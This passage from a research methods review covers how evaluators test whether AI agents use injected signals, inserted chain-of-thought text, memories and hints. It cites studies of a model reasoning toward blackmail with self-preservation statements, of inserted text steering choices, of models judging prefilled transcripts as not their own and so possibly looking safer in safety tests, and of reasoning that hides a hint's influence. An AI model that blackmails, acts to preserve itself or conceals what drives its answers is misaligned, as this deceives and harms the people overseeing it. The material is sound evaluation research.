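However, choosing resampled sentences by meaning may also select for other features. A handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost anything. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", came just after the model guessed that someone else might have the manager's passcode, and was a specific and reasonable objection to that guess. It may have worked because the model was likely to write it or because it was a better objection than the handwritten one, and the comparison can't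 separate these explanations.

Selection could also affect which points in the chain the comparison covers. Where the model would almost never express doubt, few of its candidate sentences would pass the filter. The resampled sentences could then come mostly from points where the model was already undecided and easier to sway. An evaluator could test the first possibility by rewriting each resampled sentence in wording the model would never use, keeping the specific objection, and checking whether the effect survived.

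The mathematics results also count against a general rule that on-policy edits are stronger. Resampled sentences had no local effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, although their average local effect was slightly larger. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. A reminder to check the arithmetic, for example, makes sense in almost any calculation.

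### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence is harder than adding one, because the model may express the same idea again a few lines later. An evaluator who deletes a sentence about the signal and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the idea didn't matter. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of resamplings needed before an idea stays out of the chain:

1. Cut the chain at the target sentence and have the model write a new continuation.
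2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the match is close enough, add one to the score, cut the chain at that sentence and repeat.
4. Stop when nothing in the continuation is close enough, or after a set number of rounds.

In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience. They disappeared after about one to four rounds. The researchers then compared the model's decisions in chains where the idea stayed out with its decisions when the sentence was present. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

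D = Σ p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the probability of response a with the sentence present, and p′(a) is its probability with the idea gone. For self-preservation statements, D was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible responses, this would be like a shift from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements mostly rationalize a decision that has other causes. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects.

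The larger effect of plans may partly come from how the researchers chose the chains. A chain in which the idea of blackmail never reappears will seldom end in blackmail, whatever caused the model to drop it. The near-zero result for self-preservation is harder to explain this way.

### Right answers after damaged reasoning

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested more drastic edits. They used mathematics, science and logic problems that all their models had solved, and edited the correct chains of thought at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. The model that wrote each chain then continued the edited version eight times. They counted the model as robust if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

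The table lists the seven edits, most of which changed only the last step before the cut. The right-hand column gives the median change in chain length across nine models, calculated from the published figures, which exclude the inserted text.

| Edit | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | +6% |
| Paraphrase everything up to the cut | −37% |
| Insert random characters | +18% |
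| Insert an unrelated Wikipedia passage | +158% |
| Add a wrong step | +16% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +20% |
| Insert the start of reasoning about another topic | +35% |

The models usually recovered from all seven edits, though early edits did more damage and the smallest model recovered least often. When the researchers added five wrong steps, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models still gave the right answer more than 99% of the time.

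The Wikipedia passage had almost no effect on final answers, but the typical model wrote about two and a half times as much reasoning as before to reach the same answer. An evaluator who looked only at final answers could miss this effect. The average increase was over 200%, pulled up by two models whose chains grew by more than 600%. One of them, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, also wrote about 400% more after a correct added step, so restarting a cut chain may account for much of its increase.

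Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After a passage about slavery appeared in its solution to a problem about two-digit numbers, one model wrote "Let me refocus" and went back to the problem. In unedited chains, models expressed doubt in about 15% of sentences on average. The rate jumped just after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing the model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The paraphrase kept the meaning but removed many of the hesitations, and the model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Its reasoning usually became shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. Even text that means the same as the model's own thinking may therefore lead to different reasoning.

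The researchers also had models continue edited chains that other models had started. QwQ-32B, a strong model, was robust on 97% of problems when it continued chains from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The small model was robust on 67% when it continued chains from QwQ-32B, barely more than the 65% with its own. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the chain than on which model started it.

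The models had already solved all the problems, and the question was still in the context, so a model could ignore the damaged chain and solve the problem again. Recovery may be much less common on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

### When the model must choose at once

Inserted text appears to have a much stronger effect in an experiment that gives the model no time to recover. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, collect a key and pass through a locked door to a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, wrote some reasoning and chose one of four directions.

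The researchers cut off the reasoning at many points and added text that forced an immediate answer. They measured the model's current preference by the probability it assigned to each direction. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 by the final quarter.

The researchers define the commitment point as the earliest measured point after which the preferred move never changes again. The median was 49% of the way through the reasoning, so about half the text typically came after the preference had settled. But they can identify this point only in hindsight. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the model had a 9% chance of changing its preference later.

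To test how easily the preference could change, Okcu and colleagues inserted a short passage, written as if rechecking the grid, that gave the model's second choice as the correct move, then immediately forced an answer. The table groups the results by how probable the model's eventual move was before the insertion.

| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
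| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A similar passage that named no direction changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect didn't come just from adding text. But the model may have repeated the last direction in the text, whether or not the passage recommended it. Testing a passage that mentioned the second choice without recommending it would help separate these explanations. Repetition can't fully explain the effect, because the original passage changed the move less often when the model had a strong preference.

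In another test, the researchers took the first part of the model's reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt for another, where the model had chosen a different move. When forced to answer, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision the reasoning came from, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the prompt. This happened whether the researchers borrowed the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

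The result for the first 10% is surprising because the model usually hasn't settled on a move by then. Most of the reasoning before the commitment point in these chains describes the grid, so the borrowed text may have given the model a false account of its position, which it used instead of the grid in its prompt. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases.

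### Room to recover

These findings seem to conflict, since one inserted passage almost always changed the preferred move in the grid, while other models ignored or corrected much larger edits. The likeliest explanation is the amount of reasoning between the edit and the measurement. Okcu and colleagues forced a choice at once, whereas von Recum and colleagues let the model finish. As a rough approximation:

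final effect = immediate effect × share of changes the model doesn't later reverse

Suppose an insertion changes the model's preference in 90% of cases, and the model reverses 80% of those changes if it can continue reasoning. The insertion then changes the final answer in 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% of cases. An evaluator would report a 90% effect after forcing an immediate choice, but only 18% after waiting for the final answer.

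The blackmail experiment gives some support to this explanation, because handwritten sentences often changed the model's immediate plans but had little effect on its final decisions. The explanation is still an inference, since the studies used different models and tasks and inserted very different text. The model can copy an answer from "The correct move here is LEFT", whereas "But I'm not sure" doesn't tell it what to do instead.

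A direct test would keep the grid, model and passage the same and vary how much more the model writes before it has to choose: 0, 50, 200 or 1,000 tokens. If the difference arises because some models have more room to recover, the effect of the passage should shrink as the model writes more. If the effect stays the same, the wording of the insertion or the choice of task probably matters more.

The more useful measurement depends on how people will use the agent. If the agent must act as soon as it receives a tool result, the immediate effect is relevant. If it can reason for several pages first, the immediate effect may greatly exaggerate the inserted text's influence.

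### Whether models notice

A model might also resist inserted text because it detects that someone else wrote it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*. They edited half of the chains of thought, warned the models that an edit was possible and asked whether one had occurred. The models usually did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. In early tests without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

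The models often didn't notice even when the second half of a chain was deleted. When told that someone had added an irrelevant step and asked to find it, they succeeded between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions, but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. They were about as good at spotting edits in other models' chains as in their own, so they probably relied on general signs that something was odd rather than knowledge of how they themselves reason.

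More capable models may be better at noticing inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with questions such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games. They used only questions on which a model's preference was stable, and inserted text in favor of the opposite choice. They then measured whether the model said, when asked afterwards, that the text was not its own (detection), and whether its final choice went against the text (resistance).

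The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 with inserted reasoning. Two of the figures come from the study, and the other two are calculated from its totals.

| | Resisted the text | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Said the text was not its own | 24% | 11% |
| Said the text was its own | 25% | 40% |

In about half of the cases where a model resisted the inserted text, it did not detect the insertion, so a model can reject text that it later claims as its own. The model resisted in about 69% of the cases where it detected the insertion and 38% of those where it did not. But Wang and colleagues asked about the text only after the model had made its choice. The model may have inferred that someone else wrote the text because its choice had just contradicted it.

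When a different model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models detected it much more often but didn't consistently resist it more, which suggests that detection itself causes little resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's usual preference. This is a problem for insertion tests because a model that seems unaffected by an inserted sentence may just have a strong preference, whether or not it noticed the edit.

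The model might treat text in its actual chain of thought differently, because these results come from text placed elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't let outsiders write in its hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the text in its visible reply, between tags marking it as thinking. Detection also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. With the most effective prompting, the model detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue altered conversations, the models almost never mentioned the changes.

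Detection could still distort safety tests. In one common test, evaluators give a model a transcript in which it appears to have started doing something harmful, and check whether it continues. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 said that 88% of these transcripts were not its own work. It might refuse to continue harmful actions it attributes to someone else but continue ones it had started itself, which would make it look safer than it is. The 88% is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers had no harmful transcripts that the model had written itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would mistake its own work for someone else's.

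Sometimes the clue to who wrote a text is unrelated to its content. In one set of transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its judgment about who wrote the messages, and removing them substantially changed its answers. Evaluators can delete stray tags once they find them, but an unfamiliar style or an uncharacteristic opinion is harder to remove because it is part of the text they want to test.

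## How can an evaluator check that the intervention changed the reasoning?

Before interpreting the final result, an evaluator can run a manipulation check, which measures whether the instruction to use a signal had its intended effect, separately from the outcome. The easiest check shows only that the signal reached the agent, while the hardest shows that the signal affected the agent's actions through its reasoning.

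| Check | What it would show about the investor | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The adviser's letters reach her | She doesn't read them |
| Agreement | Her trades match the advice | She would have made the same trades anyway |
| Content dependence | Different advice leads to different trades | She copies the advice without thinking about it |
| Pathway | The advice changes her view of the market, and her new view changes her trades | The advice is bad |

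### Delivery

A delivery check needs a log of whether the run reached the point where the signal was due and whether the signal then appeared in the agent's context. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) kept such a log in *Beyond End-to-End Success* for agents working through long computer-security exercises in isolated test environments. In the main exercise, the agent had to find a piece of information and use it many steps later. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15. According to the log, Flash found the information in only six runs and completed five of those. Poor memory therefore could not explain nine of its ten failures, though the completion rates alone seemed to suggest it.

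The researchers first tried repeating the information to the agent late in the exercise. Both runs got far enough to receive a message in only two of the five pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded, whether or not the message was useful. Without the log, an evaluator might have concluded that reminders don't help.

They then moved the message to just after the agent's second completed command and ran each exercise three times from the same seed. One run included a "rescue" message explaining a technical distinction that Flash seemed to be missing. Another included a placebo message with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful guidance. The third had no message. The researchers fixed the messages, the order of the runs and the main analysis in advance, and used 92 new seeds. Technical faults ended five placebo runs, which left 87 pairs.

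Flash found the information in 83 of the 87 runs with the rescue message and 57 with the placebo. The two runs in a pair differed 32 times, with 29 pairs favouring the rescue and three the placebo. The exact version of McNemar's test treats each of these 32 pairs as a coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven:

p = 2 × (C(32,0) + C(32,1) + C(32,2) + C(32,3)) / 2³² = 2 × 5,489 / 2³² ≈ 0.0000026

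Here C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 32.

Comparing with a placebo also controls for any effect of simply receiving a message. Among 85 seeds with usable runs of both kinds, Flash found the information 55 times with the placebo and 62 times with no message. This gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, the irrelevant message slightly distracted Flash.

An evaluator can fairly exclude runs that never reached the second command, because no message had arrived by then to affect which runs got that far. But excluding runs because of something that happened after the message can hide the whole effect. Among runs in which Flash found the information, it completed 86 of 88 with the rescue message and 56 of 57 with the placebo. An evaluator who looked only at those runs would have concluded that the rescue message did not help.

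When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the effect reversed. The model found the information in 72 of 91 runs with the rescue message and 90 of 91 with the placebo. The experiment doesn't explain why accurate guidance lowered the success rate, but it shows that an evaluator can't assume a signal will affect a new model the way it affected its predecessor.

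In the main Werewolf belief arm, no context exceeded its limit of 4,000 tokens, so the software had no need to cut the estimate to save space. But a signal can reach the model and still give no definite recommendation. A confidence-gated prompt intervenes only at decisions where the margin is large enough, and Gao and colleagues don't report how many decisions met that condition. Sometimes no run reaches the point being studied. In one of the security exercises, the researchers wanted to compare what agents did when they retried a plan and got a second unclear result, but none of the 20 runs got that far.

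### Agreement beyond chance

Some matches between an agent and a signal are coincidences. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for them:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Chance agreement depends on how often the agent picks each option and how often the signal points to it. In this invented example, the options are three suspects.

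| Suspect | Agent votes for | Signal ranks first | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Carl | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Dana | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The last column adds up to 41%, which is the agreement expected by chance. If the agent matches the signal in 55% of decisions, κ = (0.55 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.24, so its agreement is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

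For the Werewolf agents, we can only guess at chance agreement. If the agents chose evenly among the remaining candidates, chance agreement would be 0.125 with eight candidates and 0.20 with five. The good-side-only arm's agreement rate of 0.370 would then give a kappa of 0.28 or 0.21. The main belief arm, which includes werewolves, had an agreement rate of 0.207, which would give a kappa of 0.09 or 0.01.

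Kappa doesn't correct for evidence that the agent and the signal share. Comparing agreement when the signal is shown with agreement when the software calculates it but keeps it hidden does:

net share of decisions changed = (agreement when shown − agreement when hidden) / (1 − agreement when hidden)

Suppose the agent matches the signal in 55% of decisions when it can see the signal and 48% when it can't. The result is (0.55 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 13%. Showing the signal made a net 13% match among the decisions that would not have matched without it.

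An evaluator can also judge decisions one at a time. The agents in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) can open logs of earlier runs. Under the paper's coding rules, a log has affected an agent's next actions only if the agent says it took information from the log or acts on information that only the log supplies. Information already available to the agent doesn't count, even if the agent noticed it only because of the log. Information the agent misunderstood counts if the agent acted on it, but ideas it considered and rejected don't.

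Under these rules, the Werewolf estimate would get very little credit, because the software builds it from events the player can already see. The rules would also miss one of the main ways a summary can help, by drawing attention to something the agent had overlooked.

### Changing what the signal recommends

Shared evidence can't explain a match if the evaluator sets the signal's content at random. Suppose the software tosses a coin to decide whether the estimate ranks Carl or Dana first. If agents vote for Carl more often when it ranks him first, the ranking caused the difference:

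effect of content = P(vote for Carl | do(signal names Carl)) − P(vote for Carl | do(signal names Dana))

A shuffled signal assigns the same probabilities to the wrong players. It has the same format and is just as flat or sharp as the real estimate, but its ranking of the players is meaningless. If the good side wins as often with the shuffled estimate as with the real one, any benefit didn't come from the content. If the win rate drops to what it was with no estimate, the content probably mattered. If it drops below that, the agents were probably following the false names, which is strong evidence of uptake. Gao and colleagues have not yet run this arm.

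The agent may also notice the shuffling. For example, a seer who has checked Carl and found him innocent may see him listed as the top suspect and then distrust the whole list. To avoid this, the evaluator can shuffle only the players whose roles the agent doesn't know for certain.

An evaluator can reverse the ranking in the signal and check whether the agent's choices reverse too. If they do, the agent is using the content, as the financial advisers in *AgentDrift* did when their risk scores were reversed. If the choices stay the same, the agent may have ignored the signal, or it may have read it, compared it with other evidence and rejected it. Swapping only the top two names is less conspicuous than reversing the whole list, so the agent is less likely to reject the signal as obviously wrong.

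Graded signals show whether the agent responds to the signal's confidence level. In the next example, Carl is always the top suspect, but the evaluator varies the probability shown beside his name. The other columns show how often each of three imaginary agents votes for Carl.

| Probability shown for Carl | Agent that uses the number | Agent that uses only the ranking | Agent that ignores the signal |
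|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 85% | 60% | 40% |

Gao and colleagues advise letting an estimate's confidence determine its influence, but this works only with agents that use the number. An agent that uses only the ranking would give a near-tie as much weight as a near-certainty, so designers might need to hide near-ties from it.

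### Swapping an agent's memories

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used placebos like these to test agents' memories in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. The agents store records of earlier tasks and read some back when they start a new one. Some records are full logs of successful attempts, and others are short lessons drawn from past attempts, such as a general plan or a warning about a common mistake. The researchers altered the records in several ways.

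| Change | Full logs | Short lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the heading but delete the text below it | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffle the order of the steps | Yes | No |
| Substitute something unrelated to the task | Yes | Yes |
| Distort key details | No | Yes |
| Replace the text with meaningless symbols | No | Yes |

Deleting the logs or replacing them with unrelated ones sharply reduced success on most tasks, but changing the lessons usually made little difference. This pattern held for several newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

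One agent that carried out tasks on websites stored only lessons. When the researchers removed the lessons, its success rate fell on all four groups of tasks. But when they replaced them with unrelated lessons, distorted lessons or meaningless symbols, the agent did almost as well as with the real ones, and sometimes slightly better. An evaluator who only compared the agent with and without its lessons would have concluded that it was learning from them.

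Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons are too vague to guide the agent, that models rely more on their immediate context than on stored material, and that their existing knowledge is enough for some tasks. If the lessons are vague, the agent may not be the problem, because distorting a lesson such as "check your work carefully" removes almost no information, just as shuffling a flat estimate does. The researchers point out that larger models, which write their own lessons and should write better ones, were just as insensitive to changes in them. But these comparisons use success rates, so they could miss changes in the agent's actions that didn't affect how often it succeeded.

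Agents sometimes use what they have stored. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) found that manipulating an agent's memory before a multiple-choice test could significantly change its answers.

### Following the effect through the reasoning

An agent whose votes change with the signal may still be copying the top name. An evaluator can test whether the signal also works through the agent's reasoning by keeping the reasoning and removing the signal. Macar and colleagues did this with hints. They had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each multiple-choice question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with one, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without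 mentioning the hint.

They then asked the same question without the hint, but started the model's reasoning with the first sentence of that chain and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on. The more of the chain the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence, and the model didn't immediately abandon the biased reasoning.

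Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint seems to influence many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often comes before a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

Moving reasoning between prompts allows an evaluator to estimate how much of the hint's effect passes through the text:

effect through the reasoning = P(B | no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(B | no hint, reasoning written without it)

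Suppose the model chooses B 20% of the time without the hint and 60% with it. If it chooses B 50% of the time when it continues from reasoning written with the hint but doesn't see the hint itself, the reasoning accounts for 30 points of the 40-point increase. To measure the hint's direct effect on the answer, the evaluator can put reasoning written without the hint into a prompt that contains the hint.

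The results near the end of each chain mean little, because by then the answer has usually appeared in the text and the model only has to repeat it. The gradual rise before that point is better evidence. But the experiment used only chains that ended in the hinted answer, and such chains would probably favour that answer even without a hint. Transplanting chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would test this. If those had the same effect, the experiment would show that reasoning influences answers, but not what the hint did to the reasoning. The finding about "Wait" avoids this problem because it comes from all the chains.

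A less demanding method is to find sentences that appear more often in the reasoning when the signal is present and test whether they predict the outcome. Macar and colleagues did this with a model that screened identical CVs under different names. On average, the sentences in its reasoning statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a White man.

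This method relies on correlation, which can mislead. In the same experiment, 99% of chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, but the sentence had almost no effect because the preceding reasoning had already settled the decision. Similarly, if a Werewolf agent wrote "So I'll vote for Carl", that sentence would predict its vote almost perfectly because the agent's earlier reasoning had already settled the vote.

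### When the model mentions the signal

An agent may use a signal without mentioning it in its chain of thought, so a search that finds no mention doesn't show that the agent ignored the signal. Macar and colleagues deliberately chose 40 chains with no mention for their transplants, so those cases don't show how common such chains are. They cite a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, as earlier evidence that models leave out information that influenced them.

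An agent's mention of a signal doesn't show that it used the signal, especially if it was told to use it. The grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues shows how loosely a model's statements can be connected to its actions. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved in that direction anyway. They also asked the model about its surroundings at many points during its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six reports about the current state changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a best move to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct.

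The reports slightly improved predictions of when the model was about to abandon a good move. They came from separate runs of the model and were about the grid, not about whether the model was using a signal. Still, they show that a model can state a relevant fact correctly and act against it.

### Reading and editing the model's internal state

A probe is a small program trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model produces as it processes text. Before the model in the grid began to reason, a probe could identify with 100% accuracy whether the model was carrying the key, even in situations not seen during the probe's training. Okcu and colleagues also trained a program to predict how decided the model was between the possible moves, using activations from up to 12 tokens at the end of a piece of reasoning. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77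 with the correct values, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning.

They then edited the activations at the same place to try to make the model choose a particular move.

| Edit | How often the model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Push the activations in a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Push them equally far in a random direction | 3.6% |
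| Replace a small part of them with values from another decision | 0% |
| Replace all of them with values from another decision | 20.8% |

The inserted passage that named a move changed the model's preference far more often. Okcu and colleagues caution that their results show only that these edits didn't reliably control the model's actions, not that the model wasn't using the information. The two parts of the test were also mismatched, because the program read how decided the model was, whereas the edits tried to change which move it chose.

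If a probe found the estimate's top suspect in a Werewolf agent's activations, this would show that the activations contained information about the name, but not that the vote depended on it. There would be much better evidence of dependence if editing the activations changed the vote in the predicted direction and a random edit of the same size did not.

### When a check fails

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) gives an example of a check that failed. In 1,584 simulations, groups of ten agents faced increasing pressure from an authority figure. Some or all of the agents were instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. With Llama 3.3 70B, this instruction reduced a measure of harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". A later study in the paper tested whether the same thing happened with two other models.

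Fukui checked whether the instruction was working by dividing the number of protective expressions the agents used with the instruction by the number they used without it. A ratio above 1.2 counted as a pass. Both new models passed in a pilot with three runs per condition, but neither passed in the main experiment.

| Model | Ratio in Japanese | Ratio in English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, in earlier studies | 1.63 | 2.41 |
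| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.99 | 1.17 |

The pilot was probably too small to be reliable. Another Qwen model had already failed it, and Fukui replaced that model with the one in the table. If an evaluator keeps trying models until one passes a noisy test, that model may have passed by luck.

Fukui kept all the data and treated the failure as a finding. Fukui suggests that the instruction influenced the models but changed something other than their protective vocabulary. In English, harmful group behaviour did fall in both models, though only the fall in GPT-4o-mini was statistically significant. Fukui acknowledges that the instruction may not have influenced these models, and describes the explanation as a hypothesis for further work.

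Fukui was right to report the failure and keep the data, and the English result is reasonable evidence that the instruction affected GPT-4o-mini. The conclusion about Japanese, that the backfire is specific to Llama because neither new model showed it, is less secure. In Japanese, both models failed the check and neither showed a clear change in harmful behaviour. The instruction may have had almost no effect on them, in which case the experiment didn't test whether it would backfire.

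A check can also pass when the intended change hasn't happened. In another of Fukui's studies, an extra instruction told agents to address individuals by name instead of speaking about the group. In Japanese, the ratio of group references to individual ones fell from about 310:1 to 43:1. But 85.8% of the agents' protective remarks still appealed to group harmony, compared with about 89% in the first study. One typical remark was "Yuki-san, let's all protect each other together". A count of names could confirm that the agents had followed the instruction's wording, but not that they were responding to individuals, which was its purpose and had hardly increased.

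### When the check changes the behaviour

Manipulation checks can alter what they measure. If an evaluator asks a Werewolf agent about the estimate just before it votes, the question may prompt the agent to use an estimate it would otherwise have ignored. Checks based on logs avoid this because the agent never sees them. An evaluator who needs to ask questions can ask a separate copy of the agent, as in the simulated-user experiments, while the original continues without being questioned.

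An evaluator can also ask models about their beliefs after the event, when the questions can't influence behavior. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how models' beliefs change during Werewolf, and it collected those beliefs only after every game had finished. However, the 29 model versions it evaluated were a separate set from the seven models that played the games, so the answers show what a model reading the game would believe, not what the players believed.

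Even an exact copy of the agent answers a question that the original was never asked, so it may form an opinion about Carl only because someone asked. Its answer is more convincing if it also predicts what the original does next.

Some checks have to be part of the task, like the image descriptions that the simulator study required. Such a requirement may make an agent more careful, whatever the signal recommends. An evaluator can test for this by imposing the requirement in a randomly chosen half of the runs and comparing how agents act with and without it.

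## How should a forced-consumption test be designed?

The right design depends on whether the evaluator wants to learn if agents use a signal by default, if using it helps, or if it works through their reasoning.

| Aim | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Default use | The signal's content | The agent is free to ignore the signal |
| Benefit of use | The signal's content | The agent must use the signal |
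| Pathway | Whether the final prompt contains the signal | The reasoning that the agent continues from |

*Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparing a signal with no signal can overstate the value of the signal's content. The paper studies language models that receive documents as compressed lists of numbers instead of text. On trivia questions, one system scored 19.38 without a document and 29.88 with the passage retrieved for the question, on a measure of word overlap with accepted answers. A passage retrieved for a different question raised the score to 24.78, so about half of the 10.5-point gain didn't require the right passage. The wrong passage may mainly have changed how the system worded its answers, because its effect on how often they contained an accepted answer was uncertain.

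The researchers also found that a model can depend on a signal without benefiting from it. In a test about details from earlier in a story, erasing the memory of four systems made their predictions worse. But with their memory intact, these systems still did worse than models trained without memory. All four were poor at the task, so this may not hold for more capable systems.

### Building the four arms

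Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the belief estimate in a game like Werewolf helps the good players. The werewolves should play without it in every arm, since their top suspects are usually their own teammates. The test has four arms, because the good players get either the real estimate or a shuffled one, and the prompt either offers the estimate or requires them to follow it.

The shuffle should exclude players whose roles the agent already knows, and it should stay the same for the whole game. If it changed mid-game, the top suspect would change without any new evidence, and the agent might give the list less weight.

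A random shuffle of eight players leaves the top suspect in place one time in eight. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small code models repairing their own errors, includes a stricter placebo in which no task keeps its own error information. A similar rule in Werewolf, always moving the top suspect out of first place, would make the placebo slightly misleading. If the real top suspect is a werewolf 49.3% of the time, the other seven players include an average of 2.507 werewolves, so the new top suspect would be a werewolf 35.8% of the time. An ordinary shuffle avoids this bias because it puts a werewolf first 37.5% of the time, the same as a random choice.

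The required prompt should have the same wording for both versions of the estimate, and the offered prompt should be similar in length and tone. The evaluator should run all four arms from the same seeds, alternating between them so that any change in the model or its servers affects all four about equally.

Suppose the good side's win rates are as follows:

| | Real estimate | Shuffled estimate | Difference |
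|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Offered | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The main comparisons are:

effect of content under forcing = 0.48 − 0.41 = 0.07

effect of the instruction alone = 0.41 − 0.40 = 0.01

difference of differences = (0.48 − 0.41) − (0.40 − 0.40) = 0.07

An evaluator who tested only the real estimate would see an eight-point gain from forcing. The shuffled arms suggest that one of those points does not depend on the estimate's content.

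The difference of differences measures how much more the content matters when agents must use it. Here it equals the effect of content under forcing, because the content made no difference to the win rate when using it was optional. If the win rate with the real estimate offered but not forced had been 0.45, the effect under forcing would still be seven points, but the difference of differences would be only two, because agents would already have gained five points from the content when using it was optional.

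The instruction's one-point effect is a net figure. Agents that follow a shuffled estimate will often vote for the wrong people, but the stern wording may also make them more careful. The seven-point gap between the real and shuffled estimates could therefore include harm from false names as well as help from accurate ones. To find out whether the real estimate is better than none, the evaluator needs a fifth arm whose prompt includes no estimate, like the baseline that Gao and colleagues plan to run.

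### How much a placebo can do

Placebo effects can be large. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model carry out household tasks in a text simulation, and once in each task they showed it an outdated description of its surroundings. Four actions later, the software checked the surroundings again and gave the model the current description, which raised the success rate by 13.43 percentage points. When the software checked again but withheld the result from the model, the success rate still rose by 10.45 points.

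Most of the gain therefore didn't seem to need the new description. But in the 65 tasks that allowed a direct comparison, the full version did about three points better, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +11, so the description may have added a lot or nothing. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan without looking again raised success by only 1.49 points, so reconsideration alone probably doesn't explain the result.

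In other settings, a placebo has very little effect. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave agents an irrelevant memory about a houseplant and found no detectable change overall in which news outlets they cited. Two of the six models shifted on one measure, with p-values of about 0.02, but chance alone would produce one or two results below 0.05 across six models and five measures. Because placebo effects vary so much, evaluators need to measure them in the model and task they are studying.

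### The cost in games

Each of the four win rates adds its own uncertainty to the difference of differences. To detect a seven-point difference with 80% power, the evaluator needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.41 × 0.59 + 2 × 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.07² ≈ 1,550 games per arm

That is about 6,200 games, nearly six times as many as in the study by Gao and colleagues. Testing only the effect of content under forcing would take two arms of about 790 games each, or about a quarter of the total. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which comparison matters most. A small pilot is a poor guide to how many games are needed, because small pilots tend to overestimate effects, as *Closed-loop cognitive state control* warns about experiments on people.

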